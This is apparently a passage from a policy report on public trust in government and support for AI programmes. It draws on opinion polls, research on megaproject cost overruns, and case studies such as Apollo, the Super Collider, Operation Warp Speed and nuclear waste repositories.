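The government seems to do well in these comparisons partly because the alternative is an AI company. In Verasight's survey, 9% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. People who distrust both the government and the companies may still prefer government supervision to letting the companies supervise themselves.

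### Public ownership of AI companies

Verasight asked the same adults about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It randomly split them into two groups. Among the 849 people who read only that "a Senator" had proposed it, 69% were in favour, compared with 64% of the 841 who saw Sanders's name.

The result reached a wider audience in July through reports such as *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). A CNBC story that Stanciuc cites called the respondents US workers, but Verasight had sampled adults regardless of employment.

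Naming Sanders raised strong support from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%. Among Republicans, total support fell from 59% to 48%. The five-point difference across the whole sample could be due to chance, but the Republican figures suggest that support for an AI programme could depend partly on which politician sponsors it.

The 69% majority for taking half of an industry into public ownership is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrustful people want a smaller state. But the proposal would require nothing of most voters, because the companies' existing shareholders would bear the cost. Hetherington's argument implies that distrust matters little in such cases, so the poll does not count against it. The question also had no "not sure" option.

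A fund that holds shares could collect dividends without directing any research, so the 69% would not necessarily support nationalised development too.

### Trusting people and trusting countries

The OECD's average is lower for long-term choices than for regulating new technologies (42%) or protecting lives in an emergency (51%). Its *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that only 34% were confident that their government adequately balances the interests of present and future generations, while 44% were not. In the 29 countries that took part in both rounds, the confident share fell from 38% in 2023 to 35% in 2025.

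So people doubt government most on the kind of promise that the Social Security experiment was about. Ministers could present a public AI safety laboratory either as a service to future generations or as protection against an emergency, such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, and they might meet less doubt if they chose the emergency. Verasight's respondents would probably understand the emergency case readily, since 90% were at least somewhat concerned about large AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

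The OECD also asked people how confident they were that public agencies would meet six expectations when using AI, including lower costs, protection of personal data, human oversight of critical decisions and fair treatment. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% of people were not confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about five or six.

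People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries where more people trust the government are not consistently more hopeful. The invented example below, in which each country has 100 people, shows how both can be true.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 60 | 20 |
| Hopeful among them | 30 (50%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who do not trust it | 40 | 80 |
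| Hopeful among them | 10 (25%) | 28 (35%) |
| Hopeful in the whole country | 40 | 40 |

In both countries, people who trust the government are 25 points more likely to be hopeful about its use of AI than people who do not. Northland has three times as many trusting people, but the two countries are equally hopeful overall, because something else makes Southlanders ten points more likely to be hopeful, whether or not they trust the government. The OECD suggests that such differences could come from people's experience of digital public services or from national attitudes to technology.

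If trust caused the 25-point gap in Southland, raising the number of trusting people there from 20 to 60, with everything else unchanged, would lift the hopeful share from 40% to 50%. Other national differences can be large enough to cancel this effect, so the lack of a pattern between countries does not show that trust is irrelevant. It does mean that a government's overall trust score is a poor guide to how its public will receive an AI project.

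The survey of individuals also has weaknesses. The strongest predictor of hope was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, but the two measure nearly the same opinion. General trust in the national government was more weakly associated with hope. Hope also doesn't rise with trust across age groups. Older people trust government slightly more than younger people, but 41% of those aged 50 and over were not confident about any of the six expectations, compared with 24% of those under 30.

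People can also have doubts about government use of AI without opposing AI safety work. Someone who fears that a welfare office will use AI unfairly might be especially keen on strict testing.

### Whether distrust reduces demand or changes its form

One reading of this evidence is that distrust lowers demand for state action, so a low-trust democracy will support less of it. Hetherington's argument, the Social Security experiment and the small correlations Devine found all fit this. Another reading is that people who distrust government want much the same things done as everyone else, but are choosier about who does them and under what rules.

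The petrol tax experiment is the best evidence for the second reading, because support rose by a third when the body in charge changed, while the tax and the roads stayed the same. If distrust were a general dislike of state action, that change should have made little difference. The AI polls are weaker evidence. In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported independent reviews and 81% supported a federal power to block systems, but a review is also a milder measure.

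The first reading still partly holds. Even if a distrustful voter would support a programme run by a different institution, governments often have no other institution to offer. National legislatures approve the money for national programmes, and a local council could not run tests on a model that could help build a biological weapon. When people distrust the only institution available, their preference for a different one becomes opposition to the programme.

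People who distrust government seem to discount its promises. The discount matters when they are paying, may grow the longer they have to wait for results, and depends on who makes the promise. Voters in a low-trust democracy are therefore unlikely to stop an AI laboratory that costs them a pound or two a year, or rules whose costs fall on companies they distrust even more. Distrust is a greater danger to a national AI project that needs large sums from taxpayers for years before it shows results.

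No one has yet tested that prediction directly. A good experiment would measure people's trust, then ask them to pay for an AI programme, randomly varying the amount, the wait for results and the body in charge. The 2026 polls measured whether Americans like the idea of government action on AI, which was already fairly clear.

Of the three kinds of distrust in the Social Security experiment, only the belief that government wastes money made people less willing to wait. If AI programmes resemble pensions in this respect, a project that ran years late and far over budget would probably lose more support than one involved in a scandal about politicians' honesty.

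## Why large public projects run over budget and late

Large public projects often cost far more than their sponsors promise, which gives voters reason to believe that government wastes money. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor emeritus at Oxford, has been collecting the best-known evidence on this since the 1990s. Much of his work concerns megaprojects, which usually cost a billion dollars or more. Distrust is a likely cause of their overruns only if overruns are less common in high-trust countries.

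### What the database contains

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) draws on a database of more than 16,000 government and business projects in 126 countries. It uses figures from owners' accounts, auditors' reports and academic studies, and excludes interviews and newspaper articles. The paper compares each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the final investment decision, when the sponsor commits to building. Of the 11,011 projects that could be compared this way, 49% finished within budget.

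About 8.5% of projects are both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits, according to the journalist Dan Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Gardner wrote *How Big Things Get Done* with Flyvbjerg.

The 0.5% success rate comes from a database that includes thousands of smaller projects as well as megaprojects, though writers often quote it as the rate for megaprojects, as *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) does. Almost half of the 11,011 projects in the database are IT projects, and the 5,392 IT projects in Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, cost an average of about $10 million.

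### One in a thousand or one in 200

In an earlier, bleaker estimate, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) put the share of megaprojects that are on budget at one in ten, the share on schedule at one in ten and the share that deliver their benefits at one in ten, so that about one in a thousand does all three. The combined figure assumes that the three outcomes are independent, which is hard to believe, since a late project keeps paying its staff and lenders. Flyvbjerg also reports that each extra year of construction is associated with about 4.6 percentage points more cost overrun.

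The later figure of 0.5%, or one in 200, is five times the earlier estimate, as one would expect if the same well-run projects tend to meet all three targets. But the share of projects on budget also changed, from one in ten to about half. If the other two one-in-ten figures were right, independent chances would also give 0.5% (half times a tenth times a tenth). Delay adds to cost, which is better evidence against independence than the totals are. Settling the matter would require counting how many projects in a single sample met each target.

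### Solar farms, software and nuclear plants

The table below combines two editions of the database. The first two columns of figures come from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, and the last from Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*.

| Project type | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over | Share on or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% | 45% |
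| Roads | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% | 29% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 59% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 3% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 0% |

IT projects stay within budget almost as often as solar farms, but their average overrun is 73 times as large. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book in strategy+business, reports that 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, with an average overrun of 447%. These projects account for the entire average overrun, so the other four-fifths must come in slightly under budget on average. Nuclear plants differ in that nearly all of them go over budget.

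Flyvbjerg and colleagues model large cost overruns with a power law, in which the chance that a project's final cost exceeds some multiple of its budget is proportional to that multiple raised to the power −α. A smaller α means that extreme overruns are more common. The researchers estimate α at 2.63 for solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission, and at 0.97 for all other projects combined. Doubling the multiple therefore cuts the chance of exceeding it to about a sixth in the first group and about half in the second.

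When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. Real costs are finite because someone eventually cancels a runaway project, but the average of past projects keeps rising as worse overruns are added to the sample, so it is a poor forecast. The 0.97 probably reflects mainly IT projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* that IT was the only one of 23 project types with an α of 1 or less.

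They suggest that projects built from repeated standard parts, such as solar panels, are less risky because builders learn from each repetition, while a nuclear plant is usually one of a kind. The test of this theory is partly circular because the researchers classed the four project types with the smallest overruns as fully modular. In IT, overruns may come from parts that depend on one another. The 2022 study showed in a computer simulation that a fault in one component can spread to others and produce the pattern of rare, huge overruns.

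Flyvbjerg's ranking of energy projects is supported by a separate study, reported in pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). The nuclear plants in that study cost about twice their estimates, according to Air Quality News.

### Why estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg gives four main causes. The first is optimism. Planners concentrate on their own project and picture it going well, so they allow too little for surprises. Eurotunnel told investors in the Channel Tunnel that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half the forecast.

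The second cause is deliberate understatement. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". He thought people would approve nothing if they knew the real cost. Flyvbjerg objects that understating costs leads governments to choose worse projects. Suppose two railways would bring the same benefits. One will cost $1.5 billion, and its sponsors say so. The other will cost $2 billion, but its sponsors say $1.2 billion. Legislators who compare the estimates will pick the worse railway and mistake its overrun for bad luck.

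The third cause is lock-in, which rewards understating the cost. A half-dug tunnel is useless, so finishing it can look sensible at almost any stage, even if nobody would have started it at the true price. The fourth is exposure to rare and extreme events, which are more likely to occur during a longer project. The 1976 Montreal Olympics ended 720% over budget, and the city took 30 years to pay off the debt.

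Outsiders can rarely tell whether planners were optimistic or deceptive, since both produce a low estimate followed by an overrun. Flyvbjerg found that estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years. This is some evidence against innocent error, because experienced planners should learn from their mistakes, but optimism can also persist. The remedy depends on the cause, since better forecasts may correct optimism, but planners who understate costs on purpose will ignore them.

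### How a low estimate could breed distrust

Bad delivery most clearly leads to distrust when ministers deliberately understate costs. A minister wins approval with a low figure, the bill doubles, and voters conclude that the government either wasted the money or misled them. People who come to believe that the government wastes money may then be less willing to pay for distant benefits, as in the Social Security experiment. The next minister faces a more sceptical public and so has more reason to understate costs.

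Distrust of official estimates also hurts honest ministers. If voters have learned to double every estimate, they will assume an accurate estimate of $2 billion means $4 billion, and the project will look worse than it would with a rival's false estimate of $1 billion. Governments could remain stuck with this distrust even if nobody in office had ever lied.

The links are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for the whole chain. A large overrun may also be one of dozens of influences on a voter's opinion of government, and usually a minor one. A researcher could test whether overruns affect trust by measuring trust shortly before and after a government announces a big one, and comparing people who will pay for the project with similar people elsewhere.

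### Forecasting from finished projects

Reference class forecasting means predicting a project's cost and duration from the results of similar finished projects. The UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* calls this taking an "outside view" and traces the idea to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people underestimate costs and risks.

Suppose a government plans a public AI computing centre. Its engineers estimate that it will cost $1 billion, before inflation and with no allowance for risk, and take four years to build. Forecasters could use the distributions in the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which Oxford Global Projects, a consulting company that Flyvbjerg owns, compiled in 2020.

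1. The planners choose a reference class. Two are relevant: 149 buildings and 5,303 IT projects.
2. They match the stage of planning. The distributions cover estimates from an early outline, a developed outline and the final business case. The centre is at the final stage.
3. They read off the overruns. At that stage half of the building projects went no more than 13% over their estimates, and four in five went no more than 84% over. For IT projects, the figures are 0% and 50%.
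4. They apply each percentage to the $1 billion, as in the table.

| Basis | Buildings | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Half of past projects stayed within | $1.13 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Four in five stayed within | $1.84 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Average | $1.44 billion | $1.42 billion |
| Four in five, using the earliest estimates | $2.45 billion | $2.11 billion |

5. They decide how much risk to accept. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a "20-50-70" rule. Here it would mean asking whether the centre is worth building at the cost with a 20% chance of overrun ($1.84 billion if it resembles a building), budgeting for a 50% chance ($1.13 billion), and giving the builders a tougher target with a 70% chance. Without that target, contractors who know about a generous budget may simply spend it.

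The averages leave out the lowest and highest 5% of results, so they exclude the worst cases. That is one reason the British average for IT is 42% and not 73%.

Planners should treat schedules the same way. Four in five building projects took no more than 68% longer than planned, so the centre, planned to take four years, could take 6.7. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

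The weak point is the first step, choosing which past projects to compare with. Tolomia (2026) reports that a data centre campus in Saline Township, Michigan, went from an estimate of $7 billion in 2025 to $16 billion in April 2026. Computing centres may therefore be less predictable than solar farms, even though they consist largely of identical racks in identical halls. The choice is harder for fusion power because no finished commercial plants exist. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), the British programme combines nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects in one class. Someone planning an AI programme could similarly combine private data centres and government IT projects.

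A review in the British report describes a study of 56 construction projects in which the method beat two standard techniques, but only when the reference class was large enough and similar enough to the project. If the centre's costs overrun as those of building projects do, a government that announces $1.84 billion should stay within budget about four times in five, while one that announces $1 billion will probably overspend. But the legislature might refuse the higher figure.

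### Disputes over baselines and samples

Peter Love, a construction researcher, and colleagues have challenged Flyvbjerg's practice of measuring overruns from the decision to build. A project's design is often still changing when a government makes that decision, and some of the later cost increase pays for a larger or better project. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the award of the construction contract. Flyvbjerg replies that the decision to build is the right baseline because measuring from it shows whether decision-makers were well informed, and that contractors' bids can be artificially low. He also says that academics, governments and audit offices use the same baseline.

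The right baseline for measuring an overrun depends on the purpose. The contract price is useful for judging a builder, and the estimate at the decision to build for judging a minister. An even earlier figure may matter most for public trust, since voters remember the first price they heard. The Michigan campus more than doubled in price while its developers were still arranging the money, and a database that starts at the final decision would leave out that increase.

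Love and colleagues also criticised Flyvbjerg's samples. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, explains that such criticisms are hard to resolve because Flyvbjerg's team does not publish its list of projects, so nobody else can check the results. Chapman instead used public records to study all 138 major English road schemes completed from 2001 to 2016, with the same baseline as Flyvbjerg. The median scheme went only 2.4% over budget, and schemes in the later half of the period typically finished 6% under.

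In the Oxford data, the median overrun for 202 British road projects is 18%. Part of the gap between the two studies probably arises because the Oxford team removes contingency, the money set aside for surprises, from its estimates. A scheme with a 15% contingency that ended 2.4% over its full budget would be about 18% over its base estimate. If so, the two studies' findings on what roads cost are largely consistent, and the difference is in the baseline used to measure overruns.

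Flyvbjerg accepts that he can include only projects with good records, but he expects this to make the results look too good, because badly run organisations hide their figures. That is reasonable, though the opposite bias is also possible, since auditors and academics like to write about disasters. English roads are a favourable case, because an experienced agency had built similar things for years. Chapman's result is good evidence that overruns aren't inevitable, but it doesn't show that a government's first AI computing centre would go as well.

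### Hirschman's hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful because planners also underestimate their own ingenuity. They start worthwhile projects that they would otherwise have refused, and when trouble comes, they find solutions they could not have foreseen. He called this effect the "hiding hand".

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) uses data on 2,062 public investments to test Hirschman's claim that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. In 80% of cases, the benefits did not make up for the costs. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which went 45% over budget but brought 90% more benefit than forecast. Flyvbjerg adds that Hirschman had studied only 11 projects and admitted to stressing the unexpected successes.

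The test is strong evidence against the idea that overruns usually pay for themselves, but it has limits. Only 327 of the investments had data on both costs and benefits, and the researchers generally measured benefits in the first year of operation. They would mostly have missed benefits that appear slowly or that nobody thought to forecast. An AI safety programme would be especially hard to judge this way because its main benefit would be averting a disaster. Even so, Hirschman's argument offers little help to a government that needs public trust, because taxpayers still find out that the first price was wrong even if the overrun pays for itself.

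### Whether trust predicts delivery

None of the studies reviewed here compares overruns with survey measures of trust. Indirect evidence suggests that the link is weak. The British report found no association between world region and overruns in transport projects, and Flyvbjerg and Bester found only a few small geographic differences across 104 countries. These are crude tests, because regions such as Europe contain both high-trust and low-trust countries.

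The long record suggests that distrust is not a major cause of overruns. Flyvbjerg and Bester's data run from 1927 to 2013, mostly from the United States and Europe, and estimates became no more accurate over that time. American trust in government fell sharply after 1964, so if distrust were a major cause, overruns should have grown noticeably worse. However, a change in American projects alone could be hard to see in pooled data.

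Overruns may also be the wrong measure, because if suspicion leads to extra approvals and safeguards, planners can include their cost in the estimate and the project will be expensive but on budget. Cost per kilometre would show the expense, and metros are a good case to compare because many cities build them. The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, found that New York pays several times as much per kilometre as cities in Italy, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and South Korea.

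The ranking of countries by metro construction costs does not follow trust. South Korea built metros cheaply for years and was still a low-trust country in 2023. Paris builds them for less than London, though in 2025 the French trusted their government less than the British did. Madrid finished its metro extensions on time and on budget, according to Flyvbjerg. The New York researchers blame oversized stations, overstaffing, poor procurement and a shortage of in-house engineers, which are mostly failures of state capacity. Distrust might still contribute, for instance if legislators would rather pay consultants than hire civil servants, but the international pattern does not suggest it is a main cause.

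Chapman's example of British roads fits this. Few British adults trusted the government in 2000 on the British Social Attitudes measure, yet the road agency improved its record over the next 16 years. Chapman calls British trust high because the country ranked 15th or 16th in the OECD's figures, and on that measure the example is easier to reconcile with the view that trust matters. On either measure, steady work by one competent agency seems a more direct explanation for the improvement.

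### A testing laboratory is not a megaproject

Flyvbjerg lists ten features that make megaprojects go wrong, and a public AI safety laboratory shares some of them. Its technology is new, so its managers may think they have nothing to learn from other projects. Ministers may change its aims or leaders every few years. Any large software system it builds risks the same rare, extreme overruns as other IT projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found in *Overspend?* that the typical public IT project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned, while 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget.

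The laboratory differs from these projects in the features that cause the largest overruns. It mainly pays salaries and rents computing power, so it can start small, publish within months and expand by running more tests, without a decade of construction first. It also attracts fewer contractors who benefit from a low first estimate. Its annual budget is fixed, so it cannot easily spend three times that amount. When costs rise it tests fewer models, which is a real failure but draws less public attention than overspending. Nationalised development, which needs huge computing centres, would have nearly all ten features.

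A laboratory also lacks lock-in. This protects taxpayers, who can stop paying for it if it does poor work, but it also makes the laboratory easy to close. A new government can end a programme of a few hundred scientists on renewable contracts by leaving it out of the next budget, whereas cancelling a half-built reactor would require it to explain why it was abandoning billions of dollars of construction.

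## Which past programmes lasted when trust was low

When a programme is easy to close, it survives only if someone in power still wants it. Earlier public programmes offer some evidence on whether public trust affects their survival. A government has to build a programme, keep it funded, and get people to accept its results, and distrust might make one of these harder without affecting the others. The American trust figures below come from individual polls in Pew Research Center's *Public trust in government near historic lows*.

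### Apollo

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. The nearest readings of trust in government are 73% in 1958 and the peak of 77% in 1964. Congress provided roughly $25 billion at the prices of the time, and NASA landed six crews between 1969 and 1972.

Apollo was less popular in the 1960s than people often remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) reports that more than half of the public favoured paying for a human trip to the Moon only in October 1965, and that a majority (53%) thought Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. In a 1967 Harris poll cited by HuffPost, 46% opposed the landing and 43% supported it. According to The New Atlantis,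 most Americans were still opposed after the landing had succeeded.

Most Americans therefore trusted the government while many of them disliked its most famous programme. The AI polls of 2026 show the reverse pattern.

Launius argues that rivalry with the Soviet Union kept Apollo going. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, "I am not that interested in space", and said that only beating the Russians could justify the expense. Launius thinks a space programme needs active agreement from political leaders but only acquiescence from the public.

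NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and in 1970 the agency dropped the last three landings it had planned. Trust in government fell over the same years, to 54% in 1970, but it was still 65% in December 1966, when spending was starting to decline, so it is hard to blame the cuts on falling trust. By then NASA had also paid for much of the expensive development work, and the Vietnam War and anti-poverty programmes were competing for money.

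NASA's reputation later became better than the government's. Launius found that from 1988 to 1999 an average of more than 60% of Americans rated its work excellent or good, while trust in government ranged from 17% to 47%. Edwards-Levy reports in *Would you go to the moon?* that 80% viewed the agency favourably in an Ipsos poll taken just after the Artemis II launch in 2026. People approved of NASA even though they greatly overestimated its cost. In 1997 they guessed, on average, that it received 20% of the federal budget, when the true share was under 1%.

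### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's most powerful particle accelerator, with 10,000 magnets in a 54-mile tunnel under Texas. President Reagan and Congress backed it in 1987, when trust ranged from 41% to 47% in polls. Texas won the project the next year after bidding against 25 other states.

The estimated cost then rose quickly. The American Physical Society puts it at $5.9 billion in 1989 and nearly $11 billion in 1993. The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology* reported in 1993 that the project was 20% complete and that the final bill might reach $15 billion. Trust was 22% that March, and in October Congress cancelled the project, after more than $2 billion had been spent, including money from Texas.

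Trust had roughly halved between the collider's approval and its cancellation, but the same Congress that cancelled it kept the space station, another expensive science project that had suffered years of rising costs and redesigns. On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted by 216 to 215 to keep the station. The next day it voted by 280 to 150 to stop funding the collider. The public's trust in government cannot have changed overnight, so something other than distrust must explain the gap between the votes.

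One difference was that the station had several foreign partners. Launius found that Americans consistently liked the idea of large joint space projects with Russia. The collider's budget included $2.6 billion expected from foreign governments and Texas, but Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that the foreign money never came. Time's *The 2 Billion Hole* describes opposition to the collider from scientists in other fields, and the 25 states that lost the bid to host it presumably had less reason to support it afterwards.

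Distrust did play a part, but it was distrust of particular people and cost figures. In 1989 a senior Energy Department official had promised to build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to the American Institute of Physics (1993). Critics in Congress could see that the promise had been broken. Scientific American reports that managers never fully set up a system for tracking costs, and that this hid large overruns. The historian Michael Riordan told the magazine that the department did not trust high-energy physicists to manage such a large project, and he thought the department was partly right.

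The project was also easier to cancel than many troubled megaprojects because it was far from finished. About $2 billion had been spent and at least $9 billion more was needed, so Congress could save most of the money by stopping. A collider that was 80% complete might have survived the same overrun.

### Operation Warp Speed

Trust in the US federal government fell from 27% in April 2020 to 20% in August. On 15 May, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort by the health and defence departments to have COVID-19 vaccines ready by January 2021. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months later. By then the government had committed roughly $18 billion, using emergency money from Congress.

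The programme worked mainly by reducing companies' financial risk. Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for large-scale manufacturing. The government ordered doses in advance and paid several companies to start production while trials were still running, so a failed trial would have cost taxpayers more than shareholders. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion.

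Low trust did little harm at this stage because most Americans did not have to do anything until the vaccines were ready. Until then, the programme depended on several companies, officials with money to spend, and tens of thousands of trial volunteers.

Millions of people then had to decide whether to get vaccinated, and their decisions split by party. By the autumn of 2021, polls found that about nine in ten Democrats had received at least one dose, compared with about six in ten Republicans. Joe Biden had succeeded Donald Trump that January, early in the rollout, so a government that most Republicans distrusted was offering them vaccines that a Republican administration had commissioned.

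Trust alone does not explain the party gap, because Republicans were also less worried about the virus and many objected to vaccine mandates on principle. But if a party's credit for a programme were enough to win over its supporters, Republicans should have been keener than Democrats.

### Trust and COVID-19 in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), published in the medical journal the *Lancet*, compared trust with pandemic results across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The analysis had three stages.

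1. They estimated how many people in each country had caught the virus, correcting for missed cases. They then adjusted for conditions that governments can do little about in the short term, including season, altitude, population density and national income.
2. They tested whether the adjusted infection rates were related to 28 other factors, one at a time. These included trust in government, trust in other people, corruption, hospital beds and scores for pandemic preparedness.
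3. They examined how trust and corruption might have affected infections, by looking at how much people reduced their movements and how many were vaccinated.

Trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation in COVID-19 infections between countries and trust in other people for 16.5%, while 60.6% remained unexplained. In richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates. Preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infections. Hospital capacity had no significant relationship with them either, according to *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022) from IHME, the institute that led the study.

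The researchers also estimated how many infections there might have been if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which was at the 75th percentile. Global infections would have been 12.9% lower with Danish levels of trust in government and 40.3% lower with Danish levels of trust in other people. Those reductions would have lowered the study's estimate of 433 infections per 1,000 people to about 377 and 259, respectively.

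These results depend on trust having caused the differences, which the study could not establish. Because the study tested factors one at a time, some of the effect attributed to trust may come from something that goes with it, such as honest administration. The percentages also treat the two kinds of trust as independent, but they tend to go together, so adding the percentages would count some of the same effect twice. The researchers also had to estimate trust for countries with missing survey data.

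Despite these weaknesses, the study supports a modest role for trust in government when a policy depends on the whole population. It agrees with Devine's finding that trust was most closely related to attitudes and behaviour during the pandemic. The larger figure for trust in other people suggests that distrust between people may have done more harm than distrust of government.

### Yucca Mountain

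A 1982 US law made the federal government responsible for burying spent fuel from nuclear power stations. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces background material for a congressional hearing, describes a scientific process that was meant to select two sites. In 1987 Congress cut the comparison short and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas.

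Nevada opposed the choice from the start. Its officials pointed to the porous volcanic rock, an aquifer that drains into farmland, and the danger of moving waste across the country. The law allowed the state to object, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the objection. Congress did so in 2002, but Nevada kept fighting. Trust in government was between 38% and 46% in the first seven months of that year, still raised by the reaction to the September 2001 attacks.

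The Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026) recounts what followed. In 2004 a federal court struck down the site's radiation standard because it covered only 10,000 years, against the National Academy of Sciences' advice to look much further ahead. The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in 2008. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, when trust ranged from 18% to 26%. Funding had ended by 2012, by which time the government had spent more than $15 billion on research and dug one five-mile exploratory tunnel.

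Nevada's influence explains those dates better than falling trust does. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had opposed the project for decades, led the Senate majority from 2007 to 2015. Money was not the obstacle either, because electricity companies had paid into a fund for waste disposal, which now holds tens of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nuclear State Outreach Plan Surfaces Old Waste Hurdle*.

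The court's ruling also suggests that some of Nevada's suspicion was reasonable, since a state that trusted the federal government would have accepted a safety standard that the court found unlawful.

### Onkalo

Finland passed its Nuclear Energy Act in 1987, the same year that Congress singled out Nevada. The Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto near the beginning of the process:

1. A company asks the government for a "decision in principle" on a nuclear facility at a named site.
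2. The municipal council votes. If it refuses, the project cannot go ahead there, and neither the government nor parliament can overrule it.
3. If the council agrees, the government decides whether the project is good for society as a whole, and parliament accepts or rejects that decision.
4. The company applies for a licence to build the facility, and later for another to operate it.

Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish nuclear operators, studied several sites for a repository and chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 the next year. Construction of the tunnels, called Onkalo, began in 2004. They had cost about €1 billion by the time Posiva was awaiting its operating licence, according to a press report reproduced in CND Salisbury's *Finland Dump*.

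Finland granted that licence on 22 October 2026, the world's first for a permanent spent fuel repository. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) notes that this was 22 years after construction began. The regulator's review took more than two years longer than the ministry first requested. Onkalo is not yet open. Posiva still has to finish tests and pass a final inspection, and World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the company has given no detailed schedule for starting.

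Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, credited the stability of Finnish society as well as expertise. But trust in the government fell, from about 61% of Finns reporting high or moderately high trust in the OECD's 2021 survey to about 47% in 2023, during the licensing review. The project survived the drop, perhaps because it didn't need Eurajoki's approval again.

Finland may also have succeeded for reasons other than the veto. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, so its residents were used to the industry and benefited from its jobs and taxes. Finland also has far less waste than the United States. Onkalo can take 6,500 tonnes, while American power stations have produced over 99,000 tons, spread across 75 sites.

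The United States has opened one deep repository for nuclear waste, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. It began accepting waste from nuclear weapons work in March 1999, with strong support from the nearby town of Carlsbad. Trust in government was 31% in two polls that February and May. The plant does not hold spent fuel, which is more radioactive, but it shows that a low-trust country can find a willing host.

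The federal government is now looking for others. In January 2026 the Department of Energy asked states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste disposal with fuel plants and possibly reactors. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. The department estimates that a campus could bring up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reports that by 3 December the department had moved the three states on to drafting host agreements.

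These states volunteered when fewer than one in five Americans trusted the government always or most of the time, so the offer of money and a choice seems to have mattered more than general trust. It is too early to call the approach a success, because no state has signed a final agreement and residents may disagree with the state governments that volunteered. All three governors are Republicans dealing with a Republican administration, so they may trust Washington more than the average American does.

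Nobody is building at Yucca Mountain, but it remains the only repository site named in federal law. Nevada's two senators introduced a bill in August 2026 to end that status. One of them, Catherine Cortez Masto, welcomed the administration's change of course but said that "we cannot take anything for granted" (Nuclear News, *Bills look to boost domestic uranium enrichment, move past Yucca Mountain*, 2026).

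### Building, funding and acceptance

The table compares the programmes on the three outcomes. Trust figures are for the American question unless marked.

| Programme | Trust at approval | Trust at the end or latest stage | Built? | Kept funded? | Results accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 73% (1958), 77% (1964) | 53% (1972) | Yes | Yes, with cuts from the mid-1960s | Mostly |
| Super Collider | 41–47% (1987) | 22% (March 1993) | No | No | No results |
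| Warp Speed | 27% (April 2020) | 24% (April 2021) | Yes | Yes | Divided by party |
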